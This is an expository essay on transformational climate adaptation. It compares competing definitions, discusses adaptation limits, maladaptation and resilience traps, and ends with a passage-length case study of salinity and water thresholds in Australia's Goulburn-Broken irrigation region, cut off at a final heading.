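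Thirteen elements passed, including the root causes of vulnerability, the depth of change and distributive justice. Among experts who work on the Global South, 88 percent rated justice highly, compared with 67 percent of those who work on the Global North. The panel remained divided over whether transformational adaptation must be fast and whether it must shift power toward marginalized people, which is close to Pelling's criterion.

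Biesbroek and colleagues then drafted two definitions, and the 52 experts who stayed for the third round rated both as fairly useful. The longer one requires an adaptation to address root causes, prioritize distributive justice and avoid *maladaptation*, meaning a response that leaves people more exposed to harm. That last requirement prevents researchers from asking whether transformational adaptation is sometimes maladaptive, because it excludes maladaptive cases by definition. Resilience researchers did not require a transformation to succeed, so they could class the failed resettlement of Zimbabwean wildlife ranches as one.

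### A wine industry that moves

An example shows how far the definitions diverge. Suppose a wine company buys grapes from sixty growers in a warm inland district. It expects the district to become too hot, so it buys land 1,000 kilometers away in a cooler region that has never grown grapes. Over fifteen years it plants the same varieties there, tends them by the same methods, and stops buying from the old district.

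| Definition | What it asks | Verdict on the move |
|---|---|---|
| Kates and colleagues | Is the measure much larger, new to the region or a change of place? | Transformational, because the vineyards moved and are new to the second region |
| Walker and colleagues, 2004 | Does describing the system require new state variables? | The industry adapts, while the old district transforms if its people build a new way of making a living |
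| Pelling, 2011 | Does the political and economic order change? | Resilience, because nobody's rights or powers change |
| IPCC's Fifth Assessment, as quoted by WRI | Do fundamental attributes change in response to climate? | Probably transformational, because the assessment lists shifts in location |
| IPCC's Sixth Assessment | Do the attributes of a social-ecological system change in anticipation of climate change? | Transformational for the old district, but doubtful for the industry |
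| Biesbroek and colleagues, longer definition | Does it address root causes and distribute gains and losses fairly? | Not transformational if the sixty growers bear the loss |

Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify which system they are judging. The national wine industry keeps its grapes, methods and customers, while the old district loses its main business. But people judging only the industry would still disagree, because a change of location is sufficient for transformation according to Kates and colleagues but not under the 2004 criterion.

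The growers left behind might switch to another crop. *Incremental and transformational climate change adaptation factors in agriculture worldwide* calls a change from wheat to maize incremental because it requires no large-scale restructuring. By that standard, sixty growers who replaced their vines with an annual crop might also count as adapting incrementally, although each would have changed their daily work far more than the company had. If the crop were new to the district, the same switch would be transformational under Kates and colleagues' second class.

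Classifying an adaptation as incremental or transformational also reveals little about who loses money. Kates and colleagues note that irrigated farmland in the American Midwest and Great Plains is worth about twice as much as unirrigated cropland, which in turn is worth more than twice as much as grazing land. If the climate dried and a district switched from irrigated crops to grazing, its landowners would lose about three-quarters or more of their land's value. A company that left the district early would avoid most of this loss.

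### Limits to adaptation

None of these definitions specifies when adjustment stops being enough, though the idea of a limit comes closer. The IPCC defines an *adaptation limit* as the point at which adaptive action can no longer protect someone's objectives, or a system's needs, from intolerable risk. The limit is *hard* if no action could avoid the risk, and *soft* if options may exist but are not currently available.

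Alaskan villages faced a soft limit to adaptation because people knew how to build a village on firmer ground but lacked the money and an institution able to carry out the move. Kates and colleagues reported in 2012 that 26 villages already had worsening erosion and that climate impacts could force another 69 to move. Officials had recognized the need for more than 15 years and had authorized money 5 years earlier, yet no village had moved. Initial estimates put the cost at $20 million to $200 million for each village of 250 to 600 people, or tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per resident.

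Because limits depend on objectives, people in the same village can reach them at different times. A family that wants to go on living on its ancestral shore meets a hard limit when the shore washes away. If the family instead wants to keep the community together somewhere safe, the limit is still soft. This seems to me the most useful part of the concept, because it shows that transformational adaptation often means giving up one objective to save another. A scientist therefore cannot locate the limit by measuring erosion alone. *What is equitable resilience?* quotes a similar account, in which people turn to transformation once adaptation can no longer maintain their "objectives and values".

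### Counting transformational adaptation

In *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change*, Berrang-Ford, Siders and colleagues (2021) examined what people around the world had done to adapt. They retrieved 48,816 articles published between 2013 and 2019 from scholarly databases. A small team screened samples by hand, and a machine-learning program used their decisions to predict which of the remaining articles were relevant. The team kept only articles that documented responses people had carried out, excluding plans, models and studies of barriers. After they checked the full texts, 1,682 articles remained, about 3 percent of those retrieved.

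A network of 126 researchers extracted data on hazards, actors and results. Four of them then rated the responses in each article as low, medium or high on four dimensions.

- *Depth* is how far the response departs from existing practices and values. Changing a planting date is low, while permanently moving a village is high.
- *Scope* is how much territory, or how many sectors and institutions, the response covers.
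- *Speed* is high if people carry out the response or see results within about three years, and low if they need five years or more.
- *Limits* concerns whether people overcome the constraints on adaptation or merely run up against them.

The team combined the articles into 49 groups, one for each pairing of seven regions with seven sectors, such as food in Africa or water in Europe. They rated a group low overall only if at least three of its four dimensions were low. Even under this fairly lenient rule, most groups were low, a few were medium and none were high. Some had too little evidence to rate.

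The ratings describe what scholars write about, which may differ from what people do. The review excluded government reports, where large public projects are more likely to appear, and 82 percent of its articles described action by individuals or households. Such action usually counts as small in scope unless many people take it up, so the sample lowered the ratings. Averages can also hide a few radical cases among hundreds of modest ones. To check for bias, the team asked 70 adaptation experts among its co-authors to compare the ratings with what they knew of actual conditions. Most found the ratings about right, and those who saw errors in depth and scope more often thought the ratings too high. The experts were judging their own project, but correcting the errors they reported would make transformational adaptation appear even rarer.

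I would give the speed dimension less weight than the others. A plan like London's takes decades because it is large, and Berrang-Ford and colleagues saw signs of a trade-off between scope and speed. The 2026 expert panel could not agree that speed belongs in the definition. Dropping speed would probably raise the rating of some big public works but would not affect the low ratings for depth across nearly all regions and sectors.

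There is even less evidence on results. About 62 percent of the articles stated or implied that the responses were reducing risk or vulnerability. Only 58 articles appeared to have assessed this formally, and a closer reading found primary evidence that risk had fallen in just 30, or 1.8 percent of the total. Berrang-Ford and colleagues also warn that a high rating would not mean a response was adequate, since even a radical adjustment may fail against a severe risk, and that a modest adjustment may be enough for a mild one.

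More recent work has mostly refined the definitions or studied particular settings. *Four Principles of Transformative Adaptation to Climate Change-Exacerbated Hazards in Informal Settlements*, a 2025 review, assesses ten published attempts against four principles. It places responses on a scale from coping through incremental and reformist to transformative. To count as transformative, a response must improve equity as well as reduce climate risk, so a very effective flood wall that left the poorest residents outside it would not qualify. The development research institute IIED (2025) lists examples of transformational farming practices from Australia, Italy, Angola, Ethiopia and Mali. Such lists show that cases exist, but not how common they are. In February 2026 Biesbroek and colleagues were still citing the 2021 stocktake as evidence that few documented cases have the qualities experts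 associate with transformational adaptation, so the global picture still rests on articles published by 2019.

### Maladaptation and planned relocation

The rarity of transformational adaptation matters because incremental adaptation can increase the eventual damage. Kates and colleagues describe how this happens behind a levee. The levee stops the frequent small floods, the land behind it becomes more valuable, and more people build there. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys far more than it would have before. Putting out every small forest fire can have the same effect.

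About a third of the articles in the 2021 stocktake mentioned responses that might be counterproductive. Some of these responses harm people other than those who adapt. For example, villagers who collect rainwater upstream may secure their own supply but leave less for users downstream.

Planned relocation is the most obvious remedy for the levee problem because it moves people out of danger, but its record is mixed. After the Mississippi flood of 1993, some American communities moved off the floodplain. Kates and colleagues report that this reduced exposure only slightly, while new development elsewhere on the floodplain put more property at risk. Relocating a town therefore does little to reduce a region's flood risk unless someone also controls building on the land that remains exposed.

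Moving can also harm people directly. Berrang-Ford and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether migration reduces risk, and it harmed some of those who stayed. Where working-age people left, women who headed households had more work and fewer people to share it with. Most of these moves were by individuals and households, so the findings may not apply when a government moves a whole community.

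The resettlement on Zimbabwe's Shashe-Limpopo ranches is a closer example of that danger, although its purpose was land reform, not climate adaptation. The government settled families on plots too small to support them. A government could repeat this mistake by moving a fishing village to high ground far from the water, where families would be safe from the sea but have no way to earn a living.

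## When building resilience delays or blocks transformation

Every house people build behind a levee makes the town more expensive to move. Resilience researchers suspect that protecting a system often makes it harder to transform. In 2004 Walker and colleagues wrote that "a tension will exist" between keeping a desired system resilient to shocks and building the capacity to replace it. They expected plentiful and varied natural and built capital to help with both, but they said little about what causes the tension.

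The stability landscape partly explains how resilience can block change. In the simple equation for a system with one equilibrium, *T* was the size of the disturbance that pushes the system out of its basin. A manager who raises *T* helps the system withstand larger droughts but also makes it harder for reformers to move it to another existing basin. Transformation in the 2004 sense creates a new landscape, and the mathematics does not imply that a deep basin in the old one prevents this. If resilience obstructs that kind of change, it must do so through what people own, earn, defend and learn.

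### How maintaining a system makes it harder to replace

Suppose an irrigation district earns $60 million a year and spends $40 million on running costs, leaving $20 million. Another use of the same land would earn $100 million a year, cost $50 million to run and need $40 million to repay the loans for building it, leaving $10 million. The farmers keep irrigating, but only because the canals are already built and the money spent on them cannot be recovered. If nothing had been built yet, and canals also required $40 million a year in loan repayments, irrigation would lose $20 million a year and the farmers would choose the alternative.

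If all the canals wore out together, the farmers would have to decide again whether to keep irrigating, but canals wear out one gate at a time. A $1 million repair that preserves a $20 million surplus is obviously worth making, and so is the next one. Spending on irrigation postponed change in Australia's Goulburn-Broken catchment, and Walker and colleagues include flood-control works and ever larger fire suppression among their examples of how systems became unable to transform until it was too late.

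Subsidies that cushion each shock can also delay or block transformation. A severe drought normally drives some ranchers out of business and leaves others wondering whether to restock. If the government pays for new cattle, most will restock, and when the next drought comes, the same number of cattle will be grazing slightly poorer land. Each payment looks reasonable by itself because one drought is a weak reason to abandon a ranch. In *Disastrous consequences*, Allen, Garmestani and colleagues (2025) criticize disaster policies that aim only at a rapid return to normal. Such policies assume that future conditions will resemble past ones and that no tipping point lies ahead.

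The cattle ranchers of Zimbabwe's Lowveld fit this account fairly well, since most of them turned to wildlife only after the state withdrew its support for beef. But drought, falling profits and cattle disease also pushed them to switch, so nobody can say how long the subsidies alone delayed the change. Subsidies later helped the same ranchers buy rhinoceros and buffalo, so public money can evidently help pay for a transformation too.

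Canals and subsidies also give some people a stake in keeping the existing system, such as lenders, equipment dealers and the officials who run the scheme. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk*, part of a 2025 report for decision-makers, names industrial agriculture and fossil fuel economies as systems whose resistance to change is harmful. It argues that powerful groups may defend such systems even when they worsen inequality and damage ecosystems. If the gains would go to others, vested interests can block even a change that everyone agrees would pay for itself.

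People in a well-run system also learn mainly how to run it. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) describes how fishery scientists combine monitoring with models to estimate the largest sustainable catch, then update the estimate with data on landings. Scientists can become excellent at this without asking whether people on the coast should depend on that fish.

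Good management can hide the evidence that change is necessary. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) found that policies that smooth out short-term fluctuations could increase the risk of crossing a threshold in every case they considered. Smoothing suppressed the fluctuations that would have warned managers of declining resilience and removed stresses that may build tolerance.

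An established practice can also persist because people rarely encounter alternatives. *Modelling Socio-Psychological Drivers of Land Management Intensity* (2026) simulates land managers who influence one another. Neighbors come to manage their land in similar ways, forming clusters that limit how often anyone encounters a different practice. The shared practice then persists because attitudes, norms and the pattern of land use reinforce it. This result comes from a simulation, but the paper cites field studies of farming and forestry in which established practices outlasted changes in policy.

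Efficiency has a different effect, because cutting spare capacity reduces both transformability and resilience to large shocks rather than increasing one at the other's expense. A farm without an idle field has nowhere to try an unfamiliar crop, and a ministry without spare staff has nobody to plan for new crops. The Stockholm Resilience Centre observes that unused capacities for resilience tend to fade because short-term efficiency often takes priority over preparedness. Globaia's *Anthropocene traps* gives the example of lean supply chains, which break under shocks they could once have absorbed.

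All of these explanations are plausible, but researchers know little about their relative strength. Rocha and colleagues report that critics fault research on regime shifts and transformations for having too few comparative case studies. Even with more studies, comparison would be hard because governments probably subsidize the industries with the most workers and the strongest lobbies, and those industries would be difficult to replace even without the subsidy.

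### Rigidity traps and poverty traps

A social-ecological *trap* is a lasting and harmful mismatch between what people do and the conditions they live in. Carpenter and Brock (2008), in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*, distinguish two opposite forms. In a *rigidity trap*, strong, self-reinforcing controls leave no flexibility to adapt. The irrigation district is heading for one if its debts, subsidies and officials all depend on the same crop. In a *poverty trap*, people are too loosely connected to mobilize the ideas and resources to solve a problem.

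Researchers often discussed adaptive capacity but had few formal models of it, so Carpenter and Brock built one. In their model, too much control erodes adaptive capacity and so raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown, while too little prevents the focus that adaptation requires. As a much cruder illustration than their model, suppose adaptive capacity equals c · (1 − c), where *c* is the strength of control from 0 to 1. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases adaptive capacity from 0.09 to 0.16, but raising *c* from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces adaptive capacity from 0.16 to 0.09. The same reform, such as a stronger central water authority, could therefore help a disorganized district and harm a rigid one.

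In Carpenter and Brock's model, a shock from outside or a fluctuation in demand within the system produces a pulse of adaptive capacity, which may be strong enough to pull the system out of a poverty trap. If the model is right, a government that absorbs every shock also suppresses these pulses. But disasters can also take away what poor people need in order to adapt. For example, a fishing family that has lost its boat may have new ideas but no means of acting on them.

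Rocha and colleagues describe how such a family can become trapped. Poverty leads people to overfish. As the stock declines, they turn to more destructive methods, such as fishing with dynamite, which further reduces the stock and their incomes. Fishing harder makes things worse, and better equipment might too. The family needs either a different source of income or an agreement with its neighbors, but loose connections make an agreement difficult.

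People may stay in a social-ecological trap because of what they want, as well as because they lack the ability to leave. Boonstra, Björkvik and colleagues (2016), in *Human responses to social-ecological traps*, object that research has mostly explained traps by a lack of adaptive capacity, and they add people's desires to the explanation. The Lowveld ranchers who sold their land because they could not imagine it without cattle fit this view, since training courses would not have changed their minds.

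Timing also matters. *The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps* (2013) compares four studies and treats a trap as a process that develops when particular social and environmental events coincide. This makes traps harder to predict, because a drought relief program that does no harm in one decade could help create a trap in another if it arrives just as prices fall and the soil begins to degrade.

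### Specified and general resilience

*Specified resilience* is the resilience of a particular part of a system to a particular kind of shock, such as a rice harvest's resilience to drought. *General resilience* is the ability to handle many kinds of shock, including unanticipated ones. A system can have the first without the second. The Stockholm Resilience Centre cites research on rice farming in Nepal and Spain, where a narrow focus on fairly predictable fluctuations left the farms vulnerable to other, longer-term changes.

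The theory of *highly optimized tolerance*, which the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed around 2000, explains why this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. In a simple version, a planner divides a fixed amount of protection among several shocks so as to minimize the average loss. Suppose a ranching district has 11 units of protection, and the loss from any shock is 100 divided by the units assigned to it. Drought strikes in one year out of 4, and a cattle disease in one year out of 400. If *D* is the number of units assigned to drought, the average loss per year is:

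0.25 · 100/D + 0.0025 · 100/(11 − D)

The loss is lowest when the planner divides the units in proportion to the square roots of the two probabilities. Those square roots are 0.5 and 0.05, so the planner assigns 10 units to drought and 1 to disease.

| Division of the 11 units | Loss in a drought | Loss in an outbreak | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to drought, 1 to disease | 10 | 100 | 2.75 |
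| 5.5 to each | 18 | 18 | 4.6 |

The optimized district loses 40 percent less than the evenly protected one in an average year. But it has no protection against shocks missing from the planner's list, and it loses more than five times as much in a disease outbreak. If the disease becomes as frequent as drought, the optimized district loses 27.5 a year and the evenly protected one loses 9.1.

This fragility depends on the total amount of protection being fixed. A district that can afford more protection can reduce losses from both frequent and rare shocks, so greater robustness to one does not always mean less robustness to the other. In practice, though, protection often consists of dams and specialized staff that a district cannot quickly repurpose, so the planner's sensible decision becomes a sunk investment.

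General resilience seems easier to reconcile with transformation, because spare land and varied skills help with both surviving a surprise and starting something new. But it involves trade-offs. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* discusses *openness*, which lets seeds recolonize a damaged ecosystem and often makes people better off through trade. But too much openness also lets invasive species and bank failures spread. Harmful systems can also have general resilience. A coal company with large cash reserves and many kinds of customers is well prepared to survive almost anything, including attempts to close it.

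### The argument from scale

The main reply to this concern comes from Folke and colleagues, who argue that transformation at small scales makes resilience possible at larger ones. For example, a farm may have to become something else for the farming region to survive. They also argue that people who transform a small system draw on resilience at several scales and use crises as opportunities for change. On this view, resilience and transformation conflict mostly when both concern the same system.

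One example is no-till farming in Latin America. Ploughing controls weeds, but it leaves bare soil that heavy rain washes away. No-till farmers leave the remains of the last crop on the ground and plant through them. A few farmers in southern Brazil adopted the method in the early 1970s after severe erosion, and by the late 2000s growers in Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay were using it on tens of millions of hectares. They changed their machinery, weed control and routines, and the region kept more of its soil and went on producing grain. They also relied on larger systems, since they needed firms to make suitable planters and associations through which to share results.

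It is debatable whether any of these farms transformed. Most still grew field crops for much the same buyers, so by the 2004 criterion they seem to have adapted rather than transformed, unless soil cover counts as a new state variable. The example therefore supports the weaker claim that big changes in how individual farms work can help a region persist.

It is also unclear which larger system benefited. No-till growers usually control weeds with herbicides, and in Argentina and Brazil no-till spread with soybeans engineered to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate. Some weeds there have since evolved resistance to it. Growers became better protected against frequent heavy rain but more dependent on a chemical that can stop working, much as highly optimized tolerance would predict. Less erosion also makes large-scale soybean farming more durable, which is unwelcome to anyone who wants that land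 for forest or small mixed farms. Small-scale change can thus strengthen a system that other people want to transform.

The reply is even weaker when the harmful system is global. A Brazilian farmer can get help from banks, research stations and machinery firms outside the farm, but there is no larger economy outside the world's fossil fuel economy to provide such help. Small-scale change may also be partly offset, since a country that stops burning coal lowers the price for other countries, which may then burn more.

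According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the ocean has absorbed about 90 percent of the excess heat from greenhouse gases, and ecosystems on land and at sea have captured roughly half of human carbon dioxide emissions. The Earth's resilience gives people more time to transform, but like drought relief, it also spares them most of the consequences that might have persuaded them to change.

Larger systems can also reverse a change. In 2004 Walker and colleagues wrote that some regions in poor countries had transformed and then been "dragged back by higher-level autocratic regimes". Their example was Zimbabwe, where their case was the southeastern savanna. On the wildlife ranches that the government resettled there, skill in managing wildlife could not make up for the loss of secure title. The phrase "dragged back" reflects the landowners' view, though, not that of families who had long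 wanted land. If a transformation benefits few people at its own scale, few will defend it when a government decides to undo it.

### Weakening a harmful system on purpose

*Undesirable resilience* is the resilience of a system whose persistence harms people or ecosystems. Walker and colleagues concluded in 2004 that people in an undesirable basin should reduce its resilience. This can work because, as Rocha and colleagues explain, feedbacks keep a system in its basin, and weakening them can trigger an abrupt transition. *Modelling Socio-Psychological Drivers of Land Management Intensity* suggests ways to do this where neighbors imitate each other, including encouraging more varied practices within each locality and weakening the norms that sustain the dominant one. A government could also stop paying ranchers to restock after droughts.

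Weakening a system does not determine what replaces it. The Stockholm Resilience Centre points out that war, influenza and economic depression a century ago led to welfare states in some countries and fascist regimes in others. If people dislike the result, hysteresis may prevent them from reversing it by restoring the old conditions. Rocha and colleagues also complain that enthusiasts for "positive tipping points", such as a rapid switch to electric vehicles, often fail to ask who gains and who loses. In their view, transformations always shift power and distribute risks unequally. Calling a system "undesirable" is also a judgment, and a rancher whose drought payments end may disagree with it.

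For these reasons it seems safer to develop alternatives before undermining what exists. Carpenter, Folke and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dancing on the volcano* that societies under stress should keep up many kinds of social experiment, since these may open paths to better futures. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the paper warns that societies may embrace a new idea before testing it in "safe-fail experiments", trials small enough that failure does little damage. The paper also draws on social psychology to suggest that people who feel their way of life is threatened stop exploring and fall back on groupthink or nostalgia.

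If that is correct, deliberate weakening can defeat its own purpose, because cutting off support threatens people's way of life and makes them less willing to try the alternatives that the policy needs. The 2019 paper reflects on current events and does not test this idea, but the Lowveld case is consistent with it, since ranchers in trouble there could copy earlier trials of wildlife ranching.

More recent research gives governments a role in this. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) emphasizes existing initiatives that can act as seeds of a better system, and forms of governance that strengthen desirable outcomes over undesirable ones. It also describes a stabilization phase, in which people establish structures and feedbacks that make the new system resilient. A region that has replaced cattle with tourism will then have hotels to pay off and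 workers trained in hospitality, so if visitors stop coming, it can expect many of the same obstacles to changing again.

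## The Goulburn-Broken catchment and the future of its irrigation

Many of these obstacles exist in the Goulburn-Broken catchment, an irrigation region in the Australian state of Victoria. In 2009, researchers advised the region to consider transforming. Five years later, a follow-up study found that part of the science behind the advice was wrong.

The catchment is part of the Murray-Darling river basin. Its upper part is hilly and more than half forested, and its middle is mostly unirrigated cropland and pasture. The lower part is a plain around the city of Shepparton, where farmers irrigate about 300,000 hectares for dairy cattle and fruit. In *Resilience, Adaptability, and Transformability in the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, Australia*, Walker, Abel and colleagues (2009) report that the region has 190,000 people and produces about a quarter of Victoria's export earnings.

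### How clearing trees brings salt to the surface

Salty groundwater lies under the farms. Native trees once used much of the rain before it could soak down that far, which kept the water table deep. After colonization began around 1830, people cleared about 85 percent of the native woodland in the middle of the catchment and 98 percent in the lower part. Crops and pasture take up less water than trees, so more rain reached the groundwater and the water table rose. Irrigation raised it further because farmers bought water below cost and used too much, and because the channels leaked.

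Once the water table comes within about 2 meters of the surface, capillary action (the effect that draws water up a paper towel) pulls salty water to the top. The water evaporates and leaves the salt behind. Salt weakens plants, so they take up less water and more rain reaches the groundwater. Tree roots also work poorly in saturated soil, so lowering a high water table takes more trees than keeping it low would have.

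In 2005 John Anderies, who also worked on the 2009 assessment, published a mathematical model of this process with two connected regions, the uplands and the irrigated plains. In the model, the water table settles either deep underground or near the surface, and the deep state disappears once people clear more than 15.4 percent of the uplands. Peterson, Argent and Chiew, in *Multiple Stable States and Thresholds Within the Goulburn Catchment*, tested the model by dividing the uplands into two and then three parts. The model still had both states, but the threshold for clearing rose to between 24 and 43 percent in some parts. This hardly mattered in practice, since people had already cleared about 65 percent of the uplands.

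Walker and colleagues put the threshold at about 80 percent tree cover in the middle of the catchment, and reported an estimate that clearing had crossed it within about a decade. Because the soil was saturated, landholders would have to replant beyond 80 percent to lower the water table. Trees and other native vegetation covered less than 15 percent of the area's roughly one million hectares, so landholders would need to plant at least 650,000 hectares, much of it on working farms. The alternative was to pump out the salty groundwater. Without any replanting, that would mean pumping almost twice as much, which would exceed the legal cap on salt discharged into the Murray River.

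### Ten thresholds

Walker and colleagues identified ten controlling variables with thresholds, including the water table, and rated how sure they were that each threshold existed.

| Subsystem | Controlling variable | Level of the threshold | Certainty in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Tree cover in the middle of the catchment | About 80 percent | Known |
| Ecological | Depth of the water table | About 2 meters | Known |
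| Ecological | Soil acidity | About pH 5 | Known |
| Ecological | Nutrients in rivers and reservoirs | Critical load unknown | Known |
| Ecological | Native vegetation as wildlife habitat | About 30 percent cover | Strongly suspected |
| Ecological | Pattern of river flows | Unknown | Strongly suspected |
| Economic | Farm income relative to debt | Unknown | Strongly suspected |
| Economic | Condition of irrigation works | Unknown | Strongly suspected |
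| Economic | Presence of milk and fruit processors | Unknown | Possible |
| Social | Balance between farming and environmental values | Unknown | Strongly suspected |

All four "known" thresholds were ecological, and none of the economic or social thresholds had a numerical value. Economic thresholds are also less stable, since the level of debt that ruins a farm changes with milk and water prices, whereas the 2-meter depth depends on soil structure and is practically fixed.

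Walker and colleagues argued that managers had to consider the region's ten thresholds together, because crossing one can push the region across others. In one possible cascade, a run of wet years raises the water table, salt ruins part of each farm, and heavily indebted farmers go bankrupt. Milk and fruit spoil quickly, so processors that lose their local suppliers leave. An economic model of the region suggested that each job in dairy processing supports four in other sectors. But if voters came to care more about rivers and wildlife, the region might be less likely to cross several of the ecological thresholds.

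When Walker and colleagues wrote, a long drought had lowered the water table but left too little water for irrigation. They reported that the region would have 41 percent less surface water on average if the climate of 1997–2006 continued.

### Conditions for staying and for leaving

The regional strategy aimed to keep the existing system. Walker and colleagues concluded that this was feasible only if seven conditions held.

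1. A drier climate, pumping, replanting or some combination of them keeps the water table more than 2 meters down.
2. There is enough water for irrigation as the climate changes.
3. Investment in irrigation works reduces leaks.
4. The processing industries stay.
5. Demand for the region's produce remains strong.
6. The region keeps its native species.
7. Rivers receive enough water to go on functioning as ecosystems.

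Some of these conditions conflict. A climate dry enough to solve the salt problem by itself would probably leave too little water for irrigation, and rivers and farms need the same water. The region also controlled few of the conditions. The Goulburn Broken Catchment Management Authority (CMA), a public body that plans land and water management there, could not allocate water, pay for new channels or decide where dairy companies invested.

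Leaving the existing system would require clear evidence that it could not last, and enough influential people to accept that evidence. The region would also need capable leaders, strong social networks, trust and a way to negotiate what should come next. Walker and colleagues suggested that people negotiate by agreeing on the futures they do not want, because a future that looks ideal now may not later. Governments would have to stop paying for works and drought relief that maintain the old system. They would also have to support the people who lose out, change property rights, and invest in new skills, infrastructure and technology.

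The abstract of the 2009 paper recommends that the region seriously consider transformation, and its last sentence makes the stronger claim that the thresholds suggest transformation is needed. Walker and colleagues did not name a system to replace irrigated farming, so residents had to compare a way of life they knew with an unspecified alternative.

### What happened after the drought

The drought ended in record floods. Lake Eildon, the main reservoir, refilled in six months, although one forecast in 2010 was for six years. *Resilience, transition and transformation*, a draft technical paper from 2014, then reassessed the region.

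By that time governments had spent more than A$2 billion on irrigation in northern Victoria, which includes the Goulburn-Broken plains. The new works leaked less, which left more water for farms and rivers and slowed the rise of the water table. According to the 2014 paper, this spending had postponed the transformation of irrigated farming.

The farm economy had nevertheless moved closer to its thresholds. The number of milk processors had fallen from seven to three. The last fruit processor had announced that it would close, but a supermarket deal and state aid kept it open. The number of dairy farms had fallen by 55 percent in about a decade. There were 28 percent fewer fruit growers, but the area in production had risen by 26 percent, so orchards were becoming larger. The 2014 paper attributes these losses mainly to drought, competition and a strong Australian dollar after the 2008 financial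 crisis, whereas the cascade that Walker and colleagues described began with salt.

The groundwater then rose much faster than the 2009 assumptions predicted. Anderies's model treated it as a single layer, in which water flowed sideways from the cleared middle of the catchment to the irrigated plains. If that were right, the water table under the plains should have risen years after the rain, but it rose when the rain fell. Hydrologists now think there are two layers, separated by fairly impermeable rock. The shallow one, under the irrigated land, responds only to local rain, irrigation, leaks, drainage and pumping. The middle of the catchment feeds the deeper one.

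The 2009 assessment had overestimated the region's resilience, because salty water could approach the surface soon after heavy rain. It had also recommended planting trees in the middle of the catchment, which might have helped wildlife but would not have reduced the need to pump groundwater from under the irrigated farms. The CMA and the regional water agency avoided being caught unprepared because they were measuring water levels in boreholes and acted when the levels rose.

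### What the error means for advice based on thresholds

The correction did not change the 2-meter threshold. The mistake was in the supposed link between that depth and tree cover in another part of the catchment. Peterson and colleagues could not have found it with their test because they kept the flow from the uplands into the plains the same as in the original model, and agreement among versions of a model is weak evidence for an assumption they all share.

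The label "known" also proved unreliable. The 2014 reassessment left only one of the four "known" thresholds unchanged, the depth of the water table. The tree-cover threshold depended on the mistaken picture of the groundwater. The CMA considered the acidity threshold simplistic and planned to replace it. The nutrient thresholds were correct for a single body of water, but nutrients did not control the system at the regional scale.

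The 2014 paper gives each variable two confidence ratings, one for whether it is a controlling variable and one for the level of its threshold. Advice of this kind seems to need a third, for whether a proposed action will change the variable. Pumping would have rated high because managers could check its effect in the boreholes, and replanting low because it might have taken decades to learn whether it had worked.

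The correction weakens the argument from salt for transformation, but not the arguments from water and debt. Salt can return faster than people thought in 2009, but irrigators can control it on their own land with drains, pumps and careful watering, without reforesting other people's farms. The 2014 paper therefore narrows the recommendation. According to the paper, dryland farmers, who need less capital and no local factories, will probably adapt step by step, while irrigated farming is more likely to transform in the long term, whether or not anyone intends it.

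### Ordering actions when no one is in charge

Even if people agree that irrigation must change, there may be nobody who can carry out the change. The Murray-Darling Basin spans four states and a territory, each state has its own constitutional rights to water, and irrigators own tradable entitlements. Twenty-one regional bodies like the CMA write plans but cannot compel anyone to follow them. London's flood planners had a much easier task because authority was concentrated and few people disputed the goal.

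Abel, Wise and colleagues (2016), in *Building resilient pathways to transformation when “no one is in charge”*, propose that each group, such as irrigators, Indigenous people or conservationists, develop its own *adaptation pathway*. This is a sequence of actions that the group reorders as it learns and as conditions change. Seven criteria help decide the order. Most actions have a trigger, such as a river falling to a certain flow, rather than a fixed date. The regional body brings the groups together to negotiate where their pathways conflict.

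- *Feasibility*: whether current laws, values and knowledge allow the action.
- *Preparation*: whether other actions depend on it.
- *Thresholds*: how likely it is to prevent the crossing of a critical threshold.
- *Robustness*: whether it works under many kinds of shock.
- *Options*: whether it leaves later choices open.
- *Lead time*: how long it takes to have an effect, with slow actions starting earlier.
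- *Equity*: who gains and who loses.

Suppose a region is considering a bigger reservoir, trials of crops that need little water, and agreements to let a river flood private land. The reservoir may be popular, but it should wait because farmers would come to depend on the extra water, which would limit later options. The crop trials should come first because they are feasible now, useful in many climates, and necessary before farmers can adopt the crops widely. The flooding agreements are not feasible under current rules and would take years, which is a reason to start changing the rules immediately.

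Abel and colleagues leave the weighting of the criteria to debate and formal scoring, and they admit that the process may not lead to sustainable or fair pathways. Irrigators with secure water rights can also refuse to bargain, in which case some changes would need new laws and public compensation.

### Thresholds in a region short of water

By the early 2020s, managers had largely controlled the salt, and the most pressing thresholds concerned water. Dairy farmers and fruit growers depend on each other through the water market. Fruit trees in the region need about 105 gigaliters (105 billion liters) a year even in a drought. Dairy farmers use about 1,120 gigaliters in a year of high allocations but only about 240 in a drought, when they sell water to the orchards and buy fodder with the money.

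This arrangement has carried both industries through droughts, but it could fail if fodder runs short everywhere at once or if too many dairy farmers quit. The orchards would lose their emergency supply, and the remaining irrigators would each pay more to maintain the channels, which would drive some of them out too. Nobody has established how many dairy farms the region can lose before this happens.

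Processors have been more flexible than the 2009 assessment assumed. Dairy companies now bring in milk from western Victoria and make other foods, and many orchards have switched from growing fruit for canning to growing fruit to be sold fresh. Across the Murray-Darling Basin, irrigation water use fell by 67 percent during the drought, but the value of irrigated production fell by only 14 percent. Thresholds that depend on processors move when businesses change what they buy and sell, so warnings about them go out of date faster than warnings about soil thresholds.

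The irrigation upgrades may have brought the water thresholds closer. The main project officially saved 429 gigaliters, but irrigators who received upgrades tended to need as much water as before or more. This makes the region depend even more on irrigation, which is how a rigidity trap develops.

Almond and walnut growers downstream buy water from the Goulburn-Broken region, and the lower Goulburn River carries it to them in summer and autumn. Between 2016–17 and 2019–20, these flows reached two to three times the recommended 940 million liters a day and eroded the banks. Meanwhile, the wetlands beside the river flood too rarely. Higher releases could reach about 12,000 hectares, or 92 percent of the floodplain, but the state government will not flood private land without the owners' agreement.

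### Buybacks and the current strategy

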